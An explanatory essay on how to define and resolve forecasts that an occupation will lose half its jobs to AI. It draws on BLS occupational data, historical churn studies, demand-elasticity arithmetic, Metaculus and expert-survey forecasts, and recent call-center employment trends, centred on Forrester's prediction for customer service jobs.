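# How often occupations suddenly lose half their jobs, and how to settle forecasts of AI job loss

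## What it means for an occupation to lose half its jobs

Forecasters often predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a particular occupation to lose about half its jobs by a particular year. In *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, the research firm Forrester predicts that, by 2030, AI will eliminate 49% of current customer service jobs. Mitchell (2026) covered the forecast for the trade press that May, in *AI to wipe out 49% of customer service jobs by 2030*. A *halving* is a fall of at least 50% in an occupation's measured employment within a stated period, called its *window*. Forrester's forecast is one percentage point short of a halving, but checking it involves the same difficulties.

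Nobody could check Forrester's forecast as it stands, because it names no official occupation and gives neither a starting number nor a starting date. A forecast's *resolution criterion* is the written rule that decides whether it came true, and forecasting sites normally publish theirs in advance. On the prediction market Manifold, for example, the user Ernie posted *Of the top 18 jobs in the US in the year 2022*, a question about which of 18 large occupations will be the first to fall below half its May 2022 headcount. Ernie's rule fixes the starting month and the government table that supplies the numbers. If two occupations cross the line in the same year, the one with the larger proportional fall wins. The rule is less precise about changes to the official list of occupations, which Ernie promises only to patch "into something sensible".

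### Which occupation

Data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) settle most of these questions. BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its employer survey defines an occupation as a set of tasks that employees are paid to perform. People who do essentially the same tasks belong to the same occupation, whatever their industry or job title. Project managers, for example, could fall into several occupations because the title is so broad. When a job straddles two occupations, the coding rules favor the one that needs more skill or, if there is no difference in skill, the one that takes up more of the worker's time.

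Federal agencies sort occupations with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), a list of codes that the government revises about once a decade. The current version has 23 major groups, divided into 98 minor groups, then 459 broad occupations, then 867 *detailed occupations*. Only the detailed occupations have written definitions. The employer survey's published figures cover about 830 categories, because the survey leaves out the military and merges some occupations that are hard to tell apart.

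The outcome of a bet on a halving can depend heavily on the level of occupational classification. Customer service representatives are a detailed occupation, code 43-4051. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 2,595,750 of these jobs in May 2025. They belong to the minor group of information and record clerks, which has 5.1 million jobs and is part of the major group of office and administrative support, which has 17.8 million. If 1.3 million customer service jobs vanished and nothing else changed, the detailed occupation would halve, the minor group would shrink by about a quarter and the major group by about 7%.

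Forrester's phrase "customer service jobs" might not mean occupation code 43-4051. According to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, that code covers people who give basic or scripted information in answer to routine inquiries. It excludes people whose main work is sales, repair or technical support, and contact centers also employ people in other jobs. Nicastro's *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030* describes Forrester's model of a large contact center, where total staff fall from 1,191 to 504 over five years, a loss of 58%. Representatives fall from 1,000 to 200, a loss of 80%. Part of the gap comes from jobs that the center does not have today, such as relationship managers and builders of AI agents. The size of the forecast loss therefore depends on whether it covers an occupation or a whole workplace.

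### Which count

BLS publishes three counts that a forecaster might use.

Most forecasts rely on the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), annual estimates from a survey of employers. Twice a year, BLS and state agencies ask between 186,000 and 189,000 workplaces what their employees do and earn. Gad Levanon, a labor economist, prefers OEWS for studying detailed occupations, partly because the information comes from employers' payrolls rather than workers' descriptions of themselves. It leaves out the self-employed, such as freelance translators, and most of farming. To get a big enough sample, BLS combines six rounds of answers, spanning three years, into each annual figure, so a sudden drop in jobs shows up gradually. BLS does not encourage people to compare the figures over time, but forecasters do so because no other source is as detailed.

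The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly survey of households. It counts people, including the self-employed, while OEWS counts jobs, so someone with two jobs appears only once in the CPS. Figures for detailed occupations come out as annual averages, and the 2025 averages cover only 11 months because the federal shutdown prevented that October's interviews, as MILMI, Michigan's labor market information service, explains.

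BLS builds the third count, the National Employment Matrix, for its ten-year projections by taking the OEWS figures and adding the self-employed and some other workers whom OEWS misses. The matrix's latest figures, published in BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines*, are 170.3 million jobs in 2025, compared with 155.5 million in OEWS, and 2,666,000 customer service representatives, about 70,000 more than in OEWS.

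| Source | Who answers | Self-employed | How often figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEWS | Employers | No | Once a year, for May |
| CPS | Households | Yes | Monthly survey; detailed occupations as annual averages |
| National Employment Matrix | Nobody directly; BLS combines other sources | Yes | Once a year, with the projections |

The choice of source hardly matters for customer service, but it matters a lot for some occupations. OEWS has 51,760 photographers in May 2025, while BLS's *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, which draws on the CPS, has 216,000 for the same year. A forecast that the number of photographers will halve could be right in one source and wrong in the other.

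### Which dates, and how fast

"Current" jobs and "by 2030" are also ambiguous. When Forrester's forecast appeared, the newest OEWS figure was for May 2025, so half of the current jobs would be about 1.30 million. Ernie's question starts from May 2022, when the occupation had 2.9 million jobs, and half of that is 1.45 million. A count of 1.4 million in May 2030 would mean that the occupation had lost more than half its jobs since 2022, but not since 2025. BLS publishes each May's figures the following spring, so the May 2030 count would not be available until 2031.

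The length of the window decides how violent a halving has to be. If an occupation shrinks by the same proportion *r* every year for *n* years, the part that remains is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that equal to one half gives

*r* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*).

| Window | Steady annual fall | Customer service jobs lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20.6% | about 536,000 |
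| 5 years | 12.9% | about 336,000 |
| 10 years | 6.7% | about 174,000 |

An occupation that loses half its jobs over five years shrinks by an average of 12.9% a year. Each year's percentage applies to a smaller number of jobs than the last, so a fall of 10% a year for five years removes only 41% of the original jobs.

These rates help show how much would have to change for a forecast to come true. Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's report on the OEWS release. That is a steep drop for an occupation of this size, but at that pace employment would take about 14 years to halve. Forrester's forecast requires the annual rate to rise above 12% and stay there. BLS projects a loss of 5.3% over the whole decade to 2035.

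Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster quoted in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, notes that the number of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015. This matches the five-year rate in the table. Digital cameras had made their technology nearly obsolete, and people had largely stopped buying their main product.

### Headcount and share

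A halving, as defined above, is a fall in headcount. Some people would rather measure an occupation's share of all jobs, which can change by a different amount because total employment also changes. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (15 May 2026) reported that combined employment in 18 occupations BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8%. Their share of all jobs therefore fell by about 1%, five times as much as their headcount.

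Over longer windows, the gap between losing half of headcount and losing half of employment share depends on how fast the economy adds jobs. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) records 10.9% growth in total employment from 2015 to 2025, so an occupation whose headcount fell by 45% over that decade would have lost half its share. BLS expects only 3.5% growth over the next ten years. At that rate, a halved share means a fall in headcount of about 48%, so the distinction will matter less. It would matter again if total employment fell sharply. Ernie regrets ignoring changes in population because a dramatic fall in the number of Americans, spread evenly over all occupations, could settle the question without any occupation having done worse than the rest.

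Headcount is simpler to use because anyone can read it directly from a published table. An occupation's share of employment is arguably closer to what people mean when they say that a technology is displacing it, but calculating that share requires dividing by a total, and people can disagree about which total to use.

### Shrinking without layoffs

An occupation can lose half its jobs without anyone being laid off. According to Nicastro's account of the Forrester report, about 60% of contact center staff already leave each year, and Forrester advises managers to leave posts unfilled as people go. A center that stopped hiring could lose nearly half its staff in about a year.

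Many of those leavers take the same kind of job somewhere else, so the occupation as a whole empties much more slowly. WageDex's *Career Outlook*, which restates BLS projections for 2024 to 2034, gives about 341,700 openings a year for customer service representatives, on a base of roughly 2.8 million jobs. Since BLS expects the occupation to shrink, those openings are essentially replacements for people who retire or move to other work, about 12% of the total each year. Suppose every employer in the country stopped hiring representatives and 12% kept leaving. After five years the occupation would be 48% smaller, which is almost exactly Forrester's number. (The real figure would probably be lower, because recent hires tend to leave soonest and there would be fewer and fewer of them.)

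So the forecast could come true, but only if employers nationwide nearly stopped hiring, or cut hiring by less and also laid off many workers. Neither had happened when Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reported that customer service job postings were about 10% below their pre-pandemic level. It also warns that estimates of job shrinkage "are all over the place" and that many contact centers will not reach the projected rates of automation.

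People can also leave an occupation without leaving their employer. Nicastro describes how IKEA retrained more than 8,500 customer service representatives as interior design advisers while AI took over routine inquiries. The SOC classifies workers by their duties, so a worker in the United States who made that move would shift from code 43-4051 to another, and the count for 43-4051 would fall just as it would after a dismissal. When an occupation loses half its jobs, people who hoped to enter it are worse off, but those already in it may or may not be.

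### Base rates, and where the views part

To judge whether predicting a 49% loss in about five years is bold or ordinary, a forecaster needs to know how often similar losses have happened. The *reference class* is the set of comparable past cases, and the *base rate* is the share of them in which the event occurred, here the number of halvings per occupation per window. As an invented example, if 800 occupations went through a five-year window and 8 of them halved, the base rate would be 1%.

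Forecasters have to judge which occupations to use as the reference class. The average category in OEWS has about 187,000 jobs, and customer service has nearly 14 times as many, so a record made up mostly of small occupations may be a poor guide to it. A forecaster could look only at very large occupations, but there are few of them, so there is little history. Clerical work that an earlier technology directly affected, such as typing, might be the right comparison instead. Each choice is defensible, and they could give different answers.

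People who argue about these forecasts disagree on three questions, one of which is how rarely occupations lose half their jobs. BLS interprets the historical record as showing that technology changes occupations gradually, and forecasters who start from that record want strong evidence before they expect a collapse. Others think AI will break this pattern, and BLS acknowledges that its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than in the past.

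Some recorded halvings may not be real job losses. A revised job code, or sampling error in a small occupation, can halve the published employment count even when everyone keeps doing the same work.

Even a real halving of an occupation's headcount would not show that AI caused it, because a recession or a move of call centers overseas would also lower the count. The forecasting site Metaculus uses OEWS figures to settle the forecasts about occupations in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. It acknowledges that the changes its forecasters predict "cannot be claimed to be solely driven by AI", but argues that AI is the main reason for them. Some critics would count a job loss only if someone can show that AI caused it. The argument for using a published headcount anyway is that both sides can at least look it up.

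## The case that occupations shrink slowly and forecasts should start from history

Some economists think forecasts of job loss should start from how occupations have declined in the past. They accept that technology destroys occupations, and many expect AI to change a great deal of work, but they argue that even major inventions such as electricity took decades to change what most people did for a living. They therefore think a forecast that an occupation will lose half its jobs in five years needs evidence about that occupation strong enough to outweigh the historical record. Much of that record comes from US census data on occupations, which go back to 1850.

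### Churn since 1880

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured how much the mix of jobs changed in each decade from 1880. They sorted workers aged 18 to 64 into about 20 broad groups, such as farming, sales, and office and administrative support, and worked out each group's share of all jobs at the start and end of the decade. Their index, *churn*, adds up the changes and ignores whether each was a rise or a fall:

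churn = |change in share of group 1| + |change in share of group 2| + … + |change in share of group 20|

Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales fell from 10.8% of jobs to 9.1%, which adds 1.7 points to churn. Business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Shares always sum to 100%, so other groups gain every point that one group loses. Half of churn is therefore the smallest fraction of jobs that would have to switch groups to turn the old mix into the new one.

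By this measure, the most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, transportation's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railroads, and professional and clerical work grew quickly. Churn between 1880 and 1900 also exceeded that of any decade in the computer era, although that figure covers two decades because the paper has no data for 1890. The calmest period was 1990 to 2017, when the internet spread.

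The authors also give the shares of several large groups, from which we can calculate how long each would take to halve at its average pace.

| Group | Period | Share of all jobs | Years to halve at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1880–1970 | about 40% to about 3% | 24 |
| Farming, fastest stretch | 1940–1970 | about 16% to about 3% | 12 |
| Blue-collar work | 1960–2010 | about 40% to 20% | 50 |
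| Secretaries, typists and similar | 1990–2024 | 5.8% to 2.2% | 24 |
| Retail sales | 2013–2023 | 7.5% to 5.7% | 25 |

Farming's share of employment fell by about four percentage points a decade, and even in its worst thirty years it took about twelve years to halve. Forrester forecasts that customer service will halve in about five years.

The abstract reports that retail sales employment fell 25% in a decade, but that figure is the fall in the occupation's share of total employment. The number of retail sales jobs fell by 850,000, roughly a tenth, while the economy as a whole added more than 19 million jobs.

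The same paper also contains evidence that occupational change may have sped up recently. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but churn from 2010 to 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and churn from 2010 to 2024 was slightly higher again. Part of the increase comes from measuring longer periods, which give employment shares more time to move. The paper suggests that the faster change could be a temporary effect of the pandemic or an early sign of AI, without claiming to know which. It still predicts that, if AI disrupts the labor market, "its impact will unfold over many decades".

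### A longer record with finer categories

*False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017) extends the exercise back to 1850. Atkinson and Wu wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants faster technological change, and conclude that the American labor market has too little churn. Their index compares each occupation's growth with growth in total employment. If an occupation grew by 4% in a decade when total employment grew by 10%, they count a change of 6%. They add up these gaps, in numbers of jobs, and divide by total employment at the start of the decade.

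The official list of occupations has changed many times, so they ran the calculation twice, once with every year's jobs mapped onto the 1950 list and once with jobs from 1950 onward mapped onto the more detailed 2010 list.

| Period | Churn, 1950 list | Churn, 2010 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s and 1860s | over 50% | not available |
| 1960s | over 25% | 46% |
| 2000s | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–2015 | 6% | 10% |

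The last row covers only five years. At the same pace, a full decade would reach about 12% on the 1950 list and 20% on the 2010 list, which is not clearly lower than in the 2000s. The long decline in churn since the 1960s is harder to dismiss because it appears on both lists. Farming explains part of that decline. Farming occupations accounted for about a third of all churn in the first decade of the twentieth century and less than 3% since the 1970s.

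### How few occupations machines have eliminated

People who expect occupations to shrink slowly often say that automation has eliminated only one occupation since 1950. The claim comes from the economist James Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), which traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census through to 2010. Many had disappeared, but Bessen could largely attribute the "decline and disappearance" of only one, elevator operators, to automation.

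Even elevator operators disappeared slowly. According to Atkinson and Wu, Otis developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s, but the number of operators kept growing until it reached 114,473 in 1950, and it did not fall to practically zero until about 1990.

Bessen, though, counts an occupation as automated only if machines took over its work. He leaves out occupations whose services people stopped wanting, even if a new technology was the reason, as with telegraph operators. Fox News gives the rest of his tally as 32 occupations lost to falling demand and five to technological obsolescence. With elevator operators, that makes 38 of 271, or 14% in sixty years. A bet that an occupation would lose half its jobs would eventually have won on all 38, since an occupation has to halve before it disappears. Bessen's count is good evidence that machines rarely take over a whole job, but weaker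 evidence that occupations rarely collapse.

### Why decline is usually slow

Bessen's explanation starts with the difference between automating some of an occupation's tasks and automating all of them. If machines do everything, the jobs go. If machines do most of the work, the product becomes cheaper, customers may buy more of it, and the remaining human tasks multiply. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. For that to happen, output had to grow more than fiftyfold. Cash machines worked similarly for a while. They made bank branches cheaper to run, banks opened more branches, and from 2000 until Bessen's study the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2% a year. (Teller numbers have since fallen.)

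A little algebra shows when this protection works. Suppose a technology cuts the labor needed per unit of output to a fraction *ℓ* of its old level, and that the price falls in the same proportion. Economists describe customers' response by the *elasticity of demand*, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales grow by a factor of *ℓ*^(−*ε*), so employment becomes

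*ℓ* × *ℓ*^(−*ε*) = *ℓ*^(1−*ε*)

of what it was. If *ε* is above 1, employment grows. If it is between 0 and 1, employment shrinks, but by less than the labor saving.

Jobs also survive where the work still needs a person at one step. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, build this into a model of firms deciding whether to use AI. When AI takes over a task, someone must still review the result and correct mistakes, which takes a fraction *v* of the time the task used to take. A firm hands a task to AI only if computing and review together cost no more than a worker would. If AI takes over a share *a* of the tasks, the labor per unit is

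*ℓ* = 1 − (1 − *v*)*a*.

Even when AI does every task, a fraction *v* of the old labor remains. Together, the two formulas give the conditions for an occupation to lose half its jobs. The last column shows the case where review takes a fifth of the original time.

| Elasticity of demand | Labor per unit must fall by | Share of tasks AI must take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 75% |
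| 0.5 | 75% | 94% |
| 0.75 | 94% | impossible |
| 1 or more | no saving is enough | impossible |

These numbers tend to overstate how much rising demand protects jobs. Labor is usually only part of a product's cost, and firms may keep some of the savings as profit, so prices tend to fall by less than the labor saving, and demand grows less as a result. The protection also varies by occupation. Deming and colleagues point out that farmers had little of it because people want only so much food. Customer service representatives may have less than most, since few people would call a helpline more often because calls were cheaper for the company to answer. That puts the occupation near the top of the table.

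Bessen notes an exception, in which an occupation loses its work to a neighboring one, as typesetters did in the 1980s when desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages themselves. In US data since 1980, he found that occupations that used computers more grew faster, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of use. Much of that gain came at the expense of other occupations in the same industry, and the net effect was about 0.45% a year.

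Adopting new technology also takes time. Inventors built steam-powered machines in the early 1800s, but farmers began threshing grain with them only in the 1860s, and farm mechanization was complete only after tractor makers adopted the internal combustion engine around 1920. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, and twenty years later 3% of American homes had electric lighting. Factories were slow to switch to electricity because steam power had forced owners to crowd their machines around heavy central driveshafts, and they had to rearrange the whole floor to get the most from electric power. In the early 1920s only half of US factory capacity ran on electricity.

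In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, how far paid hours fall depends largely on how quickly AI is adopted. A sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts hours across the economy by 4.6% at once. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by about a quarter of a percent and then recover, because firms have time to expand and new products have time to appear. Hours in a single occupation could fall much further.

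A slow decline is also easier on workers. Edin, Evans and colleagues found that workers in declining occupations lost less than people who went through mass layoffs, probably because the decline took years or decades and much of it was absorbed by retirements, fewer new entrants and moves to other work. These adjustments do little to maintain headcount where turnover is high, as in customer service.

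### Does rapid progress in AI change the argument?

Most of this history predates machines that can write, talk and program. Some who expect slow change answer that organizations do not change as fast as machines improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. The delay depends on the industry, and a company that wants a chatbot to answer its phones faces nothing like a clinical trial. It also depends on policy, because Kapoor and his coauthors think institutions can ease such bottlenecks.

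In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. BLS projected modest changes over the same period. In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment* (2026), the sociologist Michael Handel compared the estimate and the projections with employment data for 2010 to 2023. He found strong support for the BLS projections and little sign of mass displacement or of a break with earlier trends.

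Handel also criticizes the method behind Frey and Osborne's figure in *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*. With a group of machine learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained an algorithm to extend the labels to about 700 occupations using nine skill scores. They never checked the labels against actual job losses. Bessen noted in 2016 that none of the 37 occupations they had labeled fully automatable, including accountants and bank loan officers, had been completely automated.

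Handel's data end about a year after the release of ChatGPT, so his result counts against Frey and Osborne but is very weak evidence about the effects of language models. Esposito and Zhang looked at jobs created and lost at US workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no relationship between these changes and an industry's exposure to language models. Their model predicts this if firms adopt AI gradually, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. Because they compare industries, they could also miss a collapse confined to one occupation.

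### What a slow average can hide

Churn is a poor way to detect the collapse of a single occupation. The average OEWS category has about 0.12% of all jobs. If it halved and the lost jobs reappeared in other broad groups, churn would rise by 0.12 points, but it would not rise at all if they reappeared in the same broad group. If ten such occupations halved in a decade, together they would add less to churn than sales alone did between 2012 and 2022. Even customer service, with about 1.7% of all jobs, would add at most 1.7 points by halving, so churn for the decade could look ordinary even if Forrester's forecast came true in full.

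Photographic process workers, a small occupation, lost half their jobs between 2010 and 2015, in one of the calmest decades for occupational change since 1880. Comparing censuses taken ten years apart also can't show whether a fall took two years or ten.

An occupation can shrink slowly nationwide even when the job losses in each place are sudden. When a telephone exchange switched to dialing, it needed almost none of its operators. According to *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, dialing nearly eliminated a major category of entry-level work "one city or exchange at a time", and by 1940, 60% of exchanges in the AT&T system used it. The national figures fell slowly because AT&T had to install equipment in each place, which software may not require.

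People who expect occupations to shrink slowly can accept all of this. They would reply that a forecaster has to name the occupation in advance, and knowing that a few small occupations will collapse is little help in picking them. They can also point out that large occupations include many kinds of jobs, and few technologies reach all of them. In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel observes that some estimates put three million truck drivers at risk from self-driving vehicles, but only 1.7 million drive heavy trucks. Some of those drive cement mixers and never make the long highway trips that suit the technology best.

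They also start from history and adjust for evidence. Handel says BLS staff typically adjust large occupations by about 10% when a trend is mature and others by 20% to 30%. They consider a 50% change possible but think carefully before projecting one.

Cautious forecasts can understate change. Handel accepts that BLS badly underestimated occupational change between 1978 and 1990, and Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that BLS projections have understated total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. That factor describes the whole economy, so applying it to one occupation gives only a rough estimate. But if the decline in customer service jobs were three times the 5.3% BLS projects, the occupation would lose about 16% of its jobs in ten years. Forrester predicts a loss three times as large as that in about half the time.

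## The case that AI will make sudden collapse common

People who expect sudden collapses accept most of the history. But they think earlier technologies, such as tractors and electric motors, spread slowly for reasons that apply much less to software, so they consider the record weak evidence about AI.

### Why AI might be different

Most earlier machines did one kind of work. The self-service elevator replaced elevator operators but not typists, so people who lost one job could look for another that machines had not taken over. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). If he is right, a customer service representative who retrains as a bookkeeper will compete with the same software there. Jerome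 Powell, while chair of the Federal Reserve, raised a similar possibility when he said that past technologies eventually created enough new jobs, but "This may be different" (quoted in Transformer, *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*).

A shared cause would also make collapses more likely to cluster. Occupations that collapse for unrelated reasons do so a few at a time. If one technology threatens dozens of occupations, a decade might bring almost no halvings or a great many, and the average from past decades would be a poor estimate of either.

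AI also improves faster than older machines did. A farmer with a tractor had to buy another to get a better one, while a company that rents an AI model over the internet can switch to a better one within months. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argued in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They drew on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

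Software also needs less installation. AT&T had to put dialing equipment into one telephone exchange after another, but a company with call centers in twelve cities can give them all the same program in the same week. Metaculus puts the share of US workers who used AI daily in May 2026 at only 15%, and its forecasters' median is 52% for 2030. (Using AI daily is a long way from being replaced by it, and running AI for a whole economy takes data centers and electricity.)

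Finally, the speed of job loss may not depend on how quickly existing companies change. If a firm built around AI can answer customers' questions for a fraction of the cost, it can take business from a rival that is still reorganizing. Molgaard, the Metaculus forecaster, expects such firms in many industries but thinks they will need several years to displace the old ones. He gives this as a reason to expect slow change, but the windows in these forecasts are also about several years long.

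Suppose every company that fully adopts AI cuts its representatives by 80%, as in Forrester's model contact center, and other companies cut none. The occupation halves once companies employing 62.5% of representatives have adopted AI (0.5 ÷ 0.8). If adopters cut 60%, the figure rises to 83%. If they cut less than half, the occupation can't halve even if every company adopts AI. American factories took about forty years after the invention of the light bulb to run half their capacity on electricity, and a five-year halving would require AI to spread further than that in an eighth of the time. The argument therefore depends on whether software can spread that fast, as well as on how good it is at the work.

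### What the best-known claims commit to

Amodei made the most quoted forecast in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The forecast isn't about any particular occupation, and the SOC groups workers by their duties, so junior and senior lawyers share a code. If 30% of the jobs in an occupation are entry-level and half of those jobs disappear, the occupation shrinks by 15%. If the losses were spread evenly, only an occupation made up entirely of entry-level jobs would halve, so Amodei's forecast could come true in full without any detailed occupation losing half its jobs.

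Amodei's later statements vary. In May 2026, Lichtenberg reports, he described a worker who automates 90% of a job and then does ten times as much of the remaining 10%. For employment to hold steady in that example, customers have to buy ten times as much. If they buy less than five times as much, which happens when the elasticity of demand is below about 0.7, the occupation loses more than half its jobs. A month later Amodei argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. By November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri 2026) reported his warning that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That forecast would be hard to get wrong, because "some" could mean very few jobs.

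The AI Futures Project's forecasts are bolder, but they concern what AI will be able to do. The November update reports that its authors all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI researchers. A company can have that preference and still keep everyone, because it doesn't have to choose between them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) similarly defines its "Automated Coder" by what the leading AI company would prefer to do about its software engineers.

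They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If employers then used it wherever they could, most office occupations would lose half their jobs, and a forecaster could pick almost any office SOC code. But the forecast includes no date for employers using it, so a headcount in May 2028 could not prove it wrong.

Anthropic's own economists, Korinek and colleagues (2026), model three paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, without assigning probabilities to them. In the most extreme, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and employment in "cognitive" occupations, roughly office work, falls 21.5% from its mid-2026 level. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) calls that path historically unprecedented. The 21.5% figure doesn't determine how many occupations would halve. If every cognitive occupation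 shrank by 21.5%, none would. If the losses fell as unevenly as possible without any occupation losing more than half, occupations with 43% of all cognitive jobs would halve and the rest would lose no jobs.

### What forecasters say when they have to give numbers

Metaculus asks forecasters for a full range of outcomes in 15 groups of occupations, all measured against 2025. The table gives a selection of the forecasts as of December 5, 2026. The middle half runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so forecasters collectively put a 25% chance on a result below it and a 25% chance on one above it.

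| Group | Median, 2030 | Median, 2035 | Middle half, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% |
| Designers | −4.9% | −7.9% | −25.7% to +6.2% |
| Laborers and movers | −1.8% | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% |
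| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| All US employment | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |

A halving lies well outside the middle half for all 15 groups, even with ten years to happen. That doesn't make it negligible. If the lower part of the developers' distribution follows a bell curve, the median and the 25th percentile imply roughly a 7–11% chance that the number of developers halves by 2035, and 1–3% by 2030. (The lower figures come from fitting the curve to logarithms, the higher ones from fitting it to percentage changes. Forecasters who give extreme outcomes more weight than a bell curve does would put the chance higher.)

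In the June 2026 figures, the middle half for developers in 2035 ran from −35.0% to +25.3%, with a median of −8.1%. The same calculation gives a 12–15% chance that developer jobs halve. Over six months, forecasters became more pessimistic about the typical outcome and much less hopeful about growth, but they thought a collapse less likely. Some of this shift may only reflect a change in who was forecasting, since their number rose from 42 to 61.

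Metaculus chose groups that each employ a sizeable share of the workforce, and groups that large mix jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't. They don't include customer service representatives or any small occupation. A forecaster could therefore accept every row of the table and still expect a dozen narrower occupations to lose half their jobs.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen to the economy if AI advanced rapidly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. They reweighted the economists by experience and region, but the survey took eight hours on average and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, so the sample may lean toward people with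 strong views on AI.

Respondents first divided their probability among three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and is at least as cheap and reliable as people. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents were reminded that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

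Economists then forecast that, in the rapid scenario, the share of adults who are working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would cause about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. They expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year by then, compared with 2.5% without any assumption about AI, while the people who work on AI expected 5.3%.

Ten million jobs is slightly more than half of today's office and administrative support jobs, so the result is consistent with many occupations losing half their jobs, or with none doing so if the losses are spread thinly. The participation rate can also stay the same when occupations lose half their jobs, because a representative who becomes a nursing assistant remains in the labor force.

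Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. If that is right, most of the disagreement about jobs would remain even if the AI Futures Project were proved correct about 2027. The survey ended nine months before the November update, and respondents might now consider the rapid scenario more likely. But in that scenario AI already outperforms every customer service agent, and the economists still forecast a change that takes decades.

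### Call centers so far

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has said that customer support would be "totally gone". Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this remark with the outsourcing industry's continued growth in the Philippines. Altman at least points to an occupation, and "totally gone" implies far more than a halving, but nobody can settle the claim without a deadline.

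The best worldwide figures on call center employment are in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which analyzes workforce data. Employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. At the average pace of decline since then, it would take about thirty years to halve.

Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year before, and the most recent fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centers grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation.

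Some call center work is also moving between countries. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that Philippine outsourcing, which includes much besides call centers, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, even argues that AI is fueling the industry's growth, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. The number of American call center jobs could therefore halve while call center employment worldwide fell only slightly.

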